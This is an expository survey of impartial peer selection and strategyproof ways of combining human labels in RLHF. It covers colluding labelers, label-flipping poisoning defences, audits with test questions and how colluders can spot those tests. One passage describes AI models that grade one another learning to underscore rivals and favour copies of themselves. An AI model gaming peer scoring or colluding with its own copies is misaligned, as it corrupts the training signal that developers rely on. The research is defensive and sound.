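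Olckers and Walsh describe similar behaviour in other settings. Employees gave lower grades to coworkers who were eligible for the same promotion, and tended to inflate the grades of those who weren't. In a laboratory task, students prepared letters for posting, then counted one another's letters and rated their quality. When these reports determined who got a bonus, students lowered both the counts and the ratings, but relied more on the ratings, where a false report is less obvious. In another experiment, each group of four included two women, at least one of whom had to receive higher pay. This rule made the women more likely to under-report each other's work, because they had become each other's closest competitors.

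### Letting each group choose from the other

A selection rule is impartial if a participant's report cannot change their own chance of being selected. The simplest way to achieve this is to divide participants into groups and have each group judge only members of the other groups.

Suppose six people compete for two prizes. A random draw puts Ana, Ben and Carla in one group and Dev, Eva and Finn in the other. Everyone scores the three people in the other group, and the person with the highest total in each group wins a prize.

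| Candidate | Scores from the other group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dev 9, Eva 8, Finn 8 | 25 |
| Ben | Dev 8, Eva 8, Finn 7 | 23 |
| Carla | Dev 4, Eva 5, Finn 3 | 12 |
| Dev | Ana 6, Ben 6, Carla 7 | 19 |
| Eva | Ana 5, Ben 6, Carla 6 | 17 |
| Finn | Ana 3, Ben 4, Carla 3 | 10 |

Ana and Dev win. Ben comes close, but the scores he gives can't help him because they only affect who wins in the other group. He could make Eva win instead of Dev, but he would still be two points behind Ana.

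The example also shows a drawback of the rule. If both groups score equally strictly, Ben is a better candidate than Dev, but he loses because each group gets exactly one prize and the draw put the two strongest candidates together.

### What impartial rules have to give up

*Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) proved that an impartial rule that must always select exactly k people needs some randomness to perform well. Participants nominate people instead of scoring them, and a rule is measured by how many nominations its winners have in total, compared with the total for the k most-nominated people. Without randomness, no such rule can guarantee any fixed fraction of that best total, however small.

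Suppose there is one prize, Ana and Ben nominate each other, and the rule picks Ana. Ben's nomination can't affect his own chance of winning, so if he withdraws it, he still loses. Ana then wins with no nominations, although Ben has one.

The problem remains even when nearly everyone wins. Take three people and two prizes, and suppose the rule leaves out Zoe when nobody nominates anyone. If Ana and Ben can each choose whether to nominate Zoe, and no other nominations are allowed, there are four possible situations. Zoe must win in the three where she has a nomination, because otherwise neither winner would have one. Ana's choice can't affect whether she wins, so for each choice Ben makes, she wins in both situations or in neither. She therefore wins in an even number of the four situations, and by the same reasoning so does Ben. The total number of prizes is then three plus two even numbers,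 which is odd. But two prizes in each of four situations make eight, so no such rule can exist. The same counting argument works for any larger contest in which at least one person must lose.

Dividing people into groups at random avoids this failure. With a single prize, one group judges and the other supplies the candidates. The most-nominated person has a 50% chance of being a candidate, and on average half of their nominations come from the judging group. The winner therefore has, on average, at least a quarter of the top number of nominations. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) raised this guarantee to a half, the most any impartial rule can achieve. Its rule puts people in a random order and counts the nominations a person makes only when that person can no longer win. If everyone has to nominate somebody, the rule guarantees at least 7/12, and no impartial rule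 can guarantee more than 3/4.

These guarantees cover the worst cases, which tend to involve very few nominations. By Fischer and Klimm's formula, the two-group rule guarantees 25% when the leading candidate has one nomination and about 44% when the leader has ten. Alon and colleagues prove that, with a suitable number of groups, the expected total also approaches the best possible total as the number of prizes grows. A conference that accepts thousands of papers can therefore lose a smaller share of that total than a committee that gives one award.

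### Rules that lose fewer good candidates

*Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2016) addresses the problem that lost Ben his prize. Under its rule, Exact Dollar Partition, everyone divides one point among the people they review in other groups. Each group's share of all the points then sets its share of the prizes, and a lottery settles any fractions of a prize. People can't give points to their own group, so they can't increase its share of the prizes.

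In one of their examples, 18 people in three equal groups compete for six prizes. The first group gives all its points to the second, and the other two give all theirs to the first. Fixed quotas would give each group two prizes, even the third, which received no points. Exact Dollar Partition gives the first group four prizes, the second two and the third none. The method can differ from fixed quotas only when there are at least three groups, because two equal groups would always give each other the same number of points.

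Aziz and colleagues compared the rules in simulations modelled on a trial by the US National Science Foundation, in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals. Exact Dollar Partition selected between 0.5% and 5% more of the top candidates than fixed quotas did, and up to 25% more in the worst cases. With 30 prizes, it picked only about one more candidate from outside the top 30 than a rule that took the highest scores, though the simulation assumed that nobody would manipulate the simpler rule.

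Credible Subset, an earlier rule that Aziz and colleagues included in the comparison, works without groups. It takes the k highest scorers and adds anyone who could have joined them by giving zero to everyone they reviewed. Suppose there are 30 prizes, each person reviews seven others, and the rule adds three people. With probability 33/37, it draws 30 winners at random from these 33. Otherwise, it selects nobody. Each of the 33 therefore wins with probability

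(33/37) × (30/33) = 30/37

or about 81%. That would still be true if the rule had added one person or six, so people in the pool can't improve their chances by changing its size. The drawback is that, in this example, nobody gets a prize about 11% of the time. Aziz and colleagues consider its performance unacceptable for practical use, even though it chooses very well when it chooses anyone.

*PEERNOMINATION* (Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, 2020) lets the number of winners vary instead. Suppose 120 people compete for 30 prizes and each ranks nine others. A quarter of the candidates should win, and a quarter of nine is 2.25, so each person nominates their top two and, with probability 25%, their third. Anyone nominated by at least five of their nine reviewers wins. A person's ranking affects only other people's results, so the rule doesn't need groups.

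In simulations, PeerNomination selected more of the best candidates than Exact Dollar Partition, except when each person did only five reviews. It usually exceeded the target number of winners by less than one person. But if reviewers disagree strongly, the number of winners can be far from the target. In a contest among three people who each rank a different person first, it might select all three or none.

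### The cost in reviewer expertise

The best reviewer for a paper may have written a competing one, and dividing people into groups rules out many of these pairings. Olckers and Walsh describe work by Dhull and colleagues (2022) on finding the most accurate assignment of reviewers that still prevents them from reviewing papers that compete with their own.

The loss depends largely on how many people are qualified to review a paper. Suppose a paper needs three reviews and a random draw splits all reviewers into two halves. If ten people are qualified, there is about a 5% chance that fewer than three will be in the half allowed to review it. If only six are qualified, the chance is 34%. The median paper at AAAI 2021 would still have had hundreds of adequate reviewers to choose from, though it might have lost the best one.

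Organisers can reduce the loss by dividing each speciality between the groups, but they must do this before they see any scores. Aziz and colleagues point out that using scores to balance the groups would again let people influence their own chances.

Joint papers make it harder to divide authors into groups. If Ana has written one paper with Ben, and Ben has written another with Carla, all three need to be in the same group. Otherwise, Ben could review papers that compete with one of his own. Long chains of coauthors could put much of a field in one group and leave too few qualified reviewers outside it. Olckers and Walsh note that the standard models fit academic peer review only when each author submits one paper, has no coauthors, and is available to review.

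### Two colluders in opposite groups

All these rules remove one person's reason to lie, but two people can still trade favours. In the six-person example, suppose Ben and Eva, who each came second in their group, agree to help each other. Eva raises her score for Ben from 8 to 10 and lowers Ana's from 8 to 7, so Ben beats Ana by 25 to 24. Ben raises his score for Eva from 6 to 8 and lowers Dev's from 6 to 5, so Eva beats Dev by 19 to 18. Neither could have won by lying without the other's help, and no score changed by more than two points.

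Impartial rules may even make it easier to do someone a favour. Eva would risk her own chances by praising a rival under an ordinary rule, but under an impartial one her scores can't affect her chances, so she loses nothing by helping a friend. Olckers and Walsh note that such rules leave participants indifferent between an honest report and any other. They also describe a field experiment in India in which entrepreneurs ranked friends and relatives too highly, especially when the rankings influenced who received a business grant.

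Organisers who know about a connection can put both people in the same group, where they can't score each other. Aziz and colleagues prove that a coalition within one group can't gain under Exact Dollar Partition. If organisers don't know about the connection, using more groups makes it more likely that the pair can score each other, because random assignment separates them about half the time with two groups and about three-quarters of the time with four.

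Randomly assigning reviewers protects better against secret partners. With 130 candidates and seven reviews each, Ben has only a 5.4% chance of reviewing his secret partner, Eva. Letting people bid for the candidates they review could raise that chance.

A better selection rule can't solve the problem completely. A rule is group-strategyproof if no coalition can lie so that all its members gain. Alon and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such rule can guarantee little more than a lottery. With 100 candidates and ten prizes, a lottery's winners have, on average, at least 10% of the total nominations held by the ten most-nominated candidates. No group-strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 10/99, or about 10.1%.

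The proof needs a coalition of only two. When there are no nominations, at least two of the 100 people, say Ana and Ben, must each have a chance of 10/99 or less, because otherwise the chances would add up to more than ten prizes. If Ana and Ben nominate each other, the rule can't let both of them gain, so one of them, say Ana, still has a chance of at most 10/99. If Ana then withdraws her nomination of Ben, her own chance can't change. She is now the only person with a nomination, yet the rule selects her at most 10/99 of the time, or about a tenth.

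This is a worst case with a single nomination, so it doesn't show that every pair of colluders will do well under every rule, or how much damage a typical coalition could do. The definition also covers only collusion in which every member improves their own chance of selection. If Carla took money to praise Ben, her own chance wouldn't improve, so a group-strategyproof rule could still allow the bribe to work.

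### Models that grade one another

Suppose a developer trains four models by having them score one another's answers and rewarding the models that rank highest. A model that gives its rivals low scores will rank higher, so training can reinforce the habit without anyone planning it. In one experiment described by Olckers and Walsh, many participants who had been encouraged to manipulate their rankings reversed them, which didn't help. Most of them found the best strategy after some nudging and a few rounds of practice, which is far less practice than a training run offers.

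Ignoring each model's score for itself would not be enough, because the model could still improve its rank by giving its rivals low scores. The developer could reward each model for the average score it receives from the others, without ranking them. Or it could split the models into two pairs that score each other, so that A and B score C and D and vice versa, and rank the models only within each pair. Under either rule, a model's scores for others would not affect its own reward in a single round. But the model would also gain nothing by scoring accurately, so the developer would have to check or reward accuracy separately.

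This protection assumes that models in opposite groups are separate participants. If A and C are copies of one model and both score their own style generously, both receive higher rewards, and training can strengthen this bias in the shared model. This can happen without coordination, because some judges already favour answers from their own model family. The developer should put all copies of a model and closely related models in the same group. But if all its models belong to one family, it has no independent model to put in the other group.

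When training is repeated, a rule that is impartial in each round can still let judges trade favours across rounds. If the scores C gives come to depend on how A scored it earlier, A can benefit in later rounds by scoring C generously.

### Labelers and vendors with something to gain

A labeler who has bet on a model, or a vendor whose largest client built it, has much the same incentive as a competitor. Keeping them from judging that model's answers isn't enough when the results feed into one overall ranking. Someone who wants model A to finish first can vote against its closest rival, B, in a comparison between B and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B's score then falls and A may overtake it. The developer would have to exclude that person from every comparison that could affect A's position.

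That is possible only if the developer knows about the interest, for example because it requires vendors to disclose their clients.

Impartial selection keeps judges from raising their own chances of winning, so it does little to improve the work of most paid labelers, who aren't candidates and have no stake in which model wins. Dividing them into groups would limit who could judge what without removing any incentive to lie. The Scale AI contributors who submitted gibberish wanted to be paid, and an impartial rule for choosing the best model wouldn't have stopped them. Labelers who want to change how the policy behaves do have a stake in the result, but they aren't candidates either. Strategyproof RLHF addresses their incentive by changing how the developer combines labels.

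## Combining labels so that a minority cannot steer the result

Suppose a developer estimates, from each labeler's choices, how much weight that person puts on detail in an answer. Four honest labelers have weights of 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.2, and a fifth fakes a weight of 50. The mean is 10.82, about nine times the highest honest weight, while the median, or middle value, is 1. A less absurd fake weight of 10.9 would still raise the mean to 3, and one person can move a mean to any value by choosing the right fake weight.

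Adding colluders who also report 50 shows where the median fails:

| Honest labelers | Colluders | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 10.82 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 17.35 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 22.01 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 25.51 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 28.23 | 50 |

While honest labelers outnumber the colluders, the median stays within the range of the honest weights. This gives strong protection here because the honest labelers almost agree. Suppose instead that five honest weights are −1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The median is 0.2, so the policy learns to give slightly more detail. Two colluders who report −50 move the median to −0.5 and reverse the preference, and they would get the same result by reporting −0.6. A median removes the benefit of exaggerating, but a few colluders can still change the result when honest labelers are closely divided.

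### How one labeler gains by lying

Kleine Buening and colleagues model k labelers who each judge n pairs of answers that the developer chose. A labeler's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and the Bradley–Terry model turns these rewards into labels. A strategic labeler picks false weights and labels as a person with those weights would. The developer wants the policy that gives labelers the highest average reward, which economists call social welfare.

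In one of their examples, two labelers (call them Ana and Ben) judge answers that have two features. Ana cares only about the first feature and Ben only about the second, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, while answer B has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. A's total reward is 1 and B's is 0.75, so if both labelers report honestly, training moves the policy towards A. But if Ana pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, A's reported total drops to 0.5 and B wins. Ana's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to zero.

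The worst case, in which one labeler ruins almost the whole policy, requires unusual conditions. The honest labelers must each care so little that their combined weight equals the most that one person can report. A liar who reports the maximum can then match all of them.

Labelers choose between answers, and the model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently they choose. Someone with a mild preference for A might pick it 70% of the time, and someone with a strong one 99% of the time, so a labeler can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than an honest person would. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that labelers can't exaggerate this way if every labeler always picks the answer they prefer. Ordinary RLHF on pooled labels then becomes strategyproof, meaning that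 no single labeler can gain by lying.

Under certain assumptions, the trained policy has the same effect on people's welfare as answering each prompt by picking a random labeler and following that person's choice. With 100 labelers who all judge the same prompts, each in effect has a 1% chance of deciding each answer. The assumptions include linear preferences and training prompts that match those the policy will receive in use. The result also doesn't cover training that pushes the policy harder towards the highest-scoring answer, which could make it almost always give the answer that a narrow majority prefers.

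### Why strategyproofness can be so costly

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that don't use chance and can elect any of at least three candidates. If no voter can ever gain by lying under such a rule, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this to RLHF by turning an election into a training problem. Candidates become answers, each with its own feature, and voters become labelers who value their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it would have to always follow the same labeler or choose from at most two fixed answers. If the method can use randomness, the only other possibility is a lottery over rules of these two kinds.

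Suppose five labelers have five different favourites but share a second choice. Training towards the second choice gives them a total reward of almost 5, while following any one of them gives about 1. With k labelers, a strategyproof method can therefore guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible total reward, which is 1% for 100 labelers. This limit comes from the labelers' incentive to lie, so even unlimited data would not raise it.

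This is a limit on what a method can guarantee in every case, so a strategyproof method may do much better on ordinary data. Breaking the decision into separate questions with two options each also avoids the theorem, because in a majority vote between two options, voting against your own preference never helps you. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this approach for prompts with two possible answers and prove that voting on each prompt separately is strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues do something similar with features.

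### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's recorded choices most probable. The algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues has five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeler's choices.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the other weights that the data can't rule out. This region is larger for a labeler with fewer labels.
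3. Pick one plausible set of weights for each labeler and take the median of each feature's weight. Doing this for every combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each possible policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The fourth step, the pessimistic one, prevents the algorithm from choosing a policy that looks good only because there is little data about it.

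The guarantee relies on the strong assumption that a policy can raise or lower the average level of each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then maximizes a feature if its median weight is positive and minimizes it if the median is negative, so only the median's sign matters. A labeler who wants more of a feature already has a positive weight for it. If the median is still negative, reporting a larger weight won't change the median, and reporting a negative weight can only lower it. If the weights are known exactly, no single labeler can gain by lying.

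In practice, features often trade off against each other. For example, a policy can't add detail to an answer while keeping it as short as possible. When features conflict like this, the size of the median weights matters again and the proof no longer applies.

Estimating weights from labels also leaves some room for manipulation. Ignoring logarithms, the most a labeler can gain is proportional to

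κ × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of labels per person, and κ is larger when that person's comparisons say little about some of the policies the algorithm could choose. Getting the square root down to 0.1 takes 1,500 labels per person with 15 features, but 400,000 with 4,000 features. A developer would therefore need a short list of features that still captures what people care about.

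The second guarantee limits how far the policy falls short of the best possible welfare. One part of the shortfall is proportional to √(d/k) and shrinks as labelers join. The other part is proportional to k × √(d/n), so going from 10 labelers to 100 takes 100 times as many labels from each of them to keep it constant. The first part also depends on the median approaching the mean as the number of labelers grows, which happens when opinions are spread evenly on both sides of the mean but not when they are lopsided.

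### Two labelers who trade votes

The guarantee against lying applies only when one labeler changes their labels and everyone else's stay fixed, so it doesn't cover two labelers who change their labels together.

The median of a set of single numbers resists coalitions. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) cites Hervé Moulin's 1980 proof that it is group-strategyproof when everyone has an ideal value and wants the result as close to it as possible. People who want a higher result have already reported values above the median, so raising those values does not change the result. They need help from someone at or below the median, and that person would lose by giving it. With an even number of voters, the usual practice of taking the midpoint of the two middle values breaks this property. If two voters want 0 and 1, the result is 0.5,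 but the first can get 0 by reporting −1. Moulin's solution amounts to adding a fictitious voter to make the number odd.

With two or more features, people can trade votes. Suppose five labelers have these weights:

| Labeler | Longer answers | More formal answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | 3 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | −1 | −1 |
| Eva | −1 | −1 |

Both medians are −1, so the policy learns to give short, informal answers. With feature levels running from −1 to 1, Ana and Ben each get a reward of −3 + 1 = −2. Ana now labels as if she liked formal answers, and Ben as if he liked long ones. Both medians become 1, the answers become long and formal, and Ana and Ben each get 3 − 1 = 2. If only Ana had lied, the answers would have been short and formal, and her reward would have fallen to −4.

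So taking the median of each feature can deter Ana from lying alone but still reward her for coordinating lies with Ben. Neither exaggerates, and each agrees with two other labelers on the feature they lie about. *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (2018) cites a 2015 result by Sui for a related problem, in which people choose a point in space and want it close to their own location. Rules based on medians are not group-strategyproof there either, and a group's incentive to lie has no upper limit.

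Another option is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports. Each report pulls on this point with the same force, however far away it is. El-Mhamdi and colleagues restate an older proof that no colluding minority can move the point wherever they like. But people can still gain by lying, and in rare arrangements of the other votes, one voter can reduce their distance from the result by an arbitrarily large factor. With many voters and a reasonably smooth distribution of reports, this factor usually has a limit. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that voters can gain by stressing the most polarised issue, which leads others to do the same until other issues no longer affect the result.

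### Planning for a share of bad labels

Strategyproof rules don't deter someone who takes a bribe or wants to damage the system. Another group of methods assumes only that the attacker controls a limited share of the data, whatever the motive.

These methods differ in what the attacker can change. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can alter a share ε of the samples, changing both the labels and the features of the items people compare. Bukharin and colleagues (2024) and Cheng and colleagues (2024) consider attackers who can only flip labels. The broader attack fits a vendor that supplies both answers and labels, while label flipping is closer to what a coalition of labelers can do.

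Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who can flip any K labels in a dataset used for DPO. The developer knows an upper limit on K but not which labels are false, and has no clean data to compare them with. Their method scores each pair of answers by how far flipping its label could shift training, which depends on how much the two answers' features differ. The score doesn't depend on which answer won, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't influence it. One version, Trim-K, deletes the K pairs with the highest scores, and another gives those pairs less weight.

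The guarantee covers every possible choice of K labels, so it makes no difference whether the people who flipped them were working together. Let N be the number of pairs and δ the highest score that remains after trimming. The surviving false labels can then shift the average training gradient by at most

K × δ / (N − K)

This is about 0.05δ when 5% of labels are flipped and about 0.43δ when 30% are. The full guarantee also includes the error from deleting honest labels.

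Yang and colleagues tested both versions on 160,000 training pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, which they call a stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far the trained policy was from one trained on clean data, with zero meaning no difference. When the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs, ordinary DPO was 0.155 away and Trim-K was 0.018 away. This attack is the best case for Trim-K, which deletes exactly the pairs that the attack corrupts. When the attacker aimed for a particular policy, DPO with a penalty on drifting from its starting point was 0.130 away, and adding trimming reduced this only to 0.118.

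The method is also less useful against small attacks. Across three datasets, versions that combined trimming or down-weighting with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of labels. At lower rates, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. The developer also loses the guarantee if K is too low, and throws away good data if it is too high. Trimming the whole dataset may therefore be a poor defence against a coalition that supplies 2% of all labels and concentrates on one topic.

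Trim-K's scores and guarantees rely on a policy that is linear in fixed features. Wu found that, in a neural reward model, swapping labels on pairs with similar rewards did more damage than swapping them on pairs with clearly different rewards. Answers with similar rewards can have different features, so both results can hold, but a developer can't assume that the pairs with the most different answers are the most dangerous.

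Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, assume an attacker who watches the model learn and chooses each false example in response. Each new example has a fixed chance of coming from the attacker. The researchers calculate a certificate, a proven upper limit on the model's average long-run loss that holds whatever strategy the attacker uses.

The proof starts by giving every possible state θ of the model a number λ(θ). In the long run, the changes in λ average out to zero, so adding them to the loss leaves its average the same. The average loss therefore can't exceed the largest possible value of

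loss(θ) + expected λ after the next update − λ(θ)

over all states of the model and all false examples the attacker could choose. Any choice of λ gives a valid limit. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions because a computer can then search for a good one. They also use the certificates to choose training settings that balance accuracy on clean data against the worst possible damage.

They calculated certificates for image classification with 1–5% of the data corrupted. Three kinds of simulated attack all did less damage than the certified maximum. They also trained simple reward models for helpfulness and correctness on HelpSteer, a dataset of scores for chatbot answers. Poor training settings left the models open to attack, and the certificates correctly showed that those settings were less safe.

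These reward models were linear, and Bose and colleagues leave deep neural networks to future work. In the image tests, they measured damage to performance on the whole task. A certificate for overall performance could stay low while a coalition reversed the model's preference on one small topic, so a developer would need to calculate a separate certificate for each topic it wanted to protect.

### Random noise and coordinated error

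Many methods for handling bad labels assume that errors are random, and correcting for random errors can make a coordinated attack worse. Suppose 70% of honest labels on a topic call the answers good, and a coalition that always votes "bad" supplies 40% of the topic's labels. Only 42% of all the labels are then "good". A developer who believes that random errors have flipped 20% of labels would estimate the true share of good answers as

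(0.42 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.37

The correction moves the estimate further from 70%. Random flips pull every result towards 50%, so correcting for them pushes the result away from 50%, even if a coalition created the majority.

A small set of trusted labels can reveal the difference. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to estimate error rates that vary from answer to answer. The method works with verdicts on single answers, such as likes and dislikes. One part of the system predicts how likely each answer's label is to have flipped from good to bad or from bad to good, and uses these probabilities to estimate the true verdicts. Training adjusts the predictions until the estimated verdicts resemble the trusted ones on similar answers.

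The reward model then learns from a corrected loss. If both error rates are 20%, the corrected loss for a "good" label is 1.33 times the usual loss for "good" minus 0.33 times the usual loss for "bad". Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the usual loss with the true label.

In three datasets, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the labels clean and corrupted the rest at random, with some answers more likely to get a wrong label than others. They measured R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the model explained. A negative R² means the model predicted those labels worse than always guessing their average would.

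| Dataset | No correction | Best rival method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

Letting the error rate vary between answers was important, since R² on HelpSteer was only 0.100 with a single rate. CleanRM's rewards also produced better policies. On one safety test, a policy based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.794 when trained on CleanRM's rewards and 0.665 when trained on rewards from an uncorrected model.

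None of these tests included a coalition, but the approach could in principle correct for one. In the example above, trusted labels would show that 70% of the topic's answers are good. If the system estimated that 40% of good answers had been labeled "bad" and that no bad answers had been labeled "good", it would divide 0.42 (the share of answers labeled "good") by 0.6 (the share of good answers labeled correctly) and recover 70%.

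That requires enough trusted labels on the topic under attack. A random 5% sample includes about 250 labels from a topic with 5,000, but only about five from a topic with 100. The correction also fails if the two error rates add up to 100% or more, as they would if a coalition controlled every label on the topic. CleanRM predicts errors from an answer's content, so it doesn't use the labeler's identity, which may be the best clue to a coalition.

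The problem is harder without trusted labels. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025), two reward models choose training data for each other. Each model passes on the pairs whose labels it predicts most easily, and the system drops the remaining 20–30% of each batch. With 40% of labels flipped at random, accuracy averaged 68.2% across several tests, compared with 62.8% for ordinary training.

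This filter removes random errors because they are hard to predict, but a coalition that always votes the same way on a topic is predictable. If it supplies most of the topic's labels, both models will probably learn its preference and reject the honest labels as noise. The second model wouldn't help, since both learn from the same data.

### When the outlier is honest

Rules that limit a dishonest minority also limit an honest one. Suppose ten labelers each place a weight on including image descriptions in answers. Seven slightly prefer answers without them and give a weight of −0.1, while the other three are blind and give a weight of 1. A policy trained on the mean, 0.23, would learn to include descriptions, but one trained on the median, −0.1, would learn to leave them out. The same ten numbers could come from seven honest labelers and three colluders who are exaggerating, and no formula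 that uses only the numbers can distinguish the two cases.

Adding labelers won't fix this. If 30% of the population is in the minority, the median stays at −0.1 however many people the developer recruits. The distribution is lopsided, so the median does not approach the mean.

Filters can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues treated pairs on which the model's predictions fluctuate as noise, and found that reward models trained only on stable pairs produced better policies than models trained on everything. They also found that the fluctuating pairs included many that people struggle to tell apart. Some of these may be questions on which different groups sincerely disagree, and if they are dropped, the reward model has to extrapolate from easier cases. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent labelers can flip majority verdicts, which suggests that the choice of filter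 matters a great deal.

Defences that limit a minority's influence should be compared with ordinary RLHF, which can also serve minority groups poorly. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) argue in *SharedRep-RLHF* that a single reward model for all labelers favours the dominant groups. MaxMin-RLHF instead learns a reward model for each group and trains the policy to help whichever group is worst off, but they found that it performs poorly when that group is a minority. Their method learns what the groups' preferences have in common, and won up to 20% more comparisons.

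Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for harm to individuals in the choices of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Under both ordinary RLHF and a strategyproof rule that gave every labeler equal influence, some people were worse off than if the model had picked between the two answers at random. They propose that the developer maximise total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below a chosen minimum, which in effect gives more weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. This removed the worst harm but lowered average welfare, and protecting a small number of people caused most of that loss.

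They also have some evidence that strategyproof rules sacrifice a limited amount of welfare in practice. In theory, the random-labeler rule can lose almost all of the possible welfare when a small group cares intensely and everyone else mildly disagrees. That pattern did not arise in their data on chatbot answers, kidney allocation, food donations or moral dilemmas, and the rule lost a limited share of welfare. However, they inferred how strongly people felt from their choices between pairs, which may not reflect how much an issue matters in someone's life.

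Protecting whoever seems worst off also gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof, using the same two answers as in the first example. Ana again cares only about the first feature, but Ben now gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Answer A gives both of them a reward of 0.5, while B gives Ana 0.75 and Ben 0.375, so the method should choose A. If Ana pretends to hate the second feature, A appears to give her a reward of zero. The method then chooses B to protect her, which lowers Ben's reward to 0.375.

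People could tell the same lie under a floor for individuals, because the floor depends on what they report. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that a floor can also protect a group, based on the group's average preference. A developer could reserve a group floor for a group whose membership it can confirm, such as blind users recruited through an organisation that knows them. Colluders would then have to join the group and make up a substantial part of it before they could use its protection.

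## Audits, payments and penalties

Combining labels carefully limits the effect of a false label, but it gives a labeler no reason to turn down a bribe. A developer can try to create one by making honest work pay better than dishonest work.

### Audits against known answers

The simplest method is to mix in test items whose answers the developer already knows, and to withhold money or future work from labelers who get them wrong. For someone who cares only about money, cheating doesn't pay if

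p × L > G

where p is the chance of getting caught, L is the resulting loss and G is the gain from cheating. Suppose 5% of items are tests and a labeler who fails one loses $300 of future work. One false label then has an expected cost of $15. Twenty false labels have a 64% chance of hitting at least one test, so they cost about $192 on average. The labeler should refuse $100 for the twenty but accept $500.

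Honest people also make mistakes. If they get each test right 95% of the time, someone who takes 20 tests has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong. If a developer penalised only labelers who got four or more wrong, it would penalise 1.6% of honest labelers and almost everyone who answers at random. But a person who lies on a random tenth of items would be penalised only about 30% of the time, and one who lies only on a topic without tests would be penalised no more often than an honest labeler.

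Adding test questions helps less than basic statistics would suggest. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a labeler who earns a bonus by passing a test with n questions. More questions would quickly remove luck from the result if effort stayed fixed, but a more precise test also lets labelers relax until they are only just above the pass mark, where luck still matters. At best, the variance of the result falls in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of only about 2.4.

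Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend checking labelers with questions that have clear answers and look like ordinary work. In an experiment with 90 people, such questions separated accurate labelers from inaccurate ones better than obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to pick the first option. To find clear questions, they used a reward model's most confident predictions, which matched human choices over 90% of the time on most of the datasets they examined.

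Test questions with clear answers measure effort well but don't reliably detect dishonesty, because a coalition has the most influence on close questions, where a dissenting answer doesn't prove that a labeler is dishonest. Using a reward model to choose the test questions is also risky, because if a coalition has already distorted that model, the test could mark honest labelers wrong.

Colluders can also work together to identify the tests. Suppose each ordinary item goes to three of 1,000 labelers, while every labeler gets the same 50 tests. If ten colluders compare the items they received, they will almost never find an ordinary item that two of them have seen, so any item they share is probably a test. They can answer the shared items honestly and lie on the rest. A larger set of tests that changes often makes this harder. It is better still for the developer to choose which items to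 check after the labels are in and have trusted people judge those items again, because colluders then can't recognise in advance which items will be checked.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) calculates how often a developer must check labelers' work to make careful effort worthwhile. Labelers get a flat rate for unchecked work and a reward based on accuracy for checked work. The minimum checking rate is the cost of careful work divided by the extra reward it earns when checked. If the effort of working carefully is worth 10 cents per item, and a checked answer earns 60 cents on average with care and 10 cents without, the developer must check at least 10/50, or 20%, of items.

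This calculation can fail when labelers use AI. If a labeler can copy answers from a chatbot and earn 55 cents on checked items, working carefully adds only 5 cents, and even checking every item doesn't make the extra effort worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that paying for accuracy leads to this problem as AI improves. It proposes a payment rule based on "sentinel audits" that keeps some human effort worthwhile at a finite cost, however accurate the AI becomes.

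### Paying for informative agreement

When there is no known answer, a developer can compare labelers' answers with one another. Paying labelers for agreement would reward them all for always picking the first answer. Peer prediction instead pays for answers that help predict what other labelers said.

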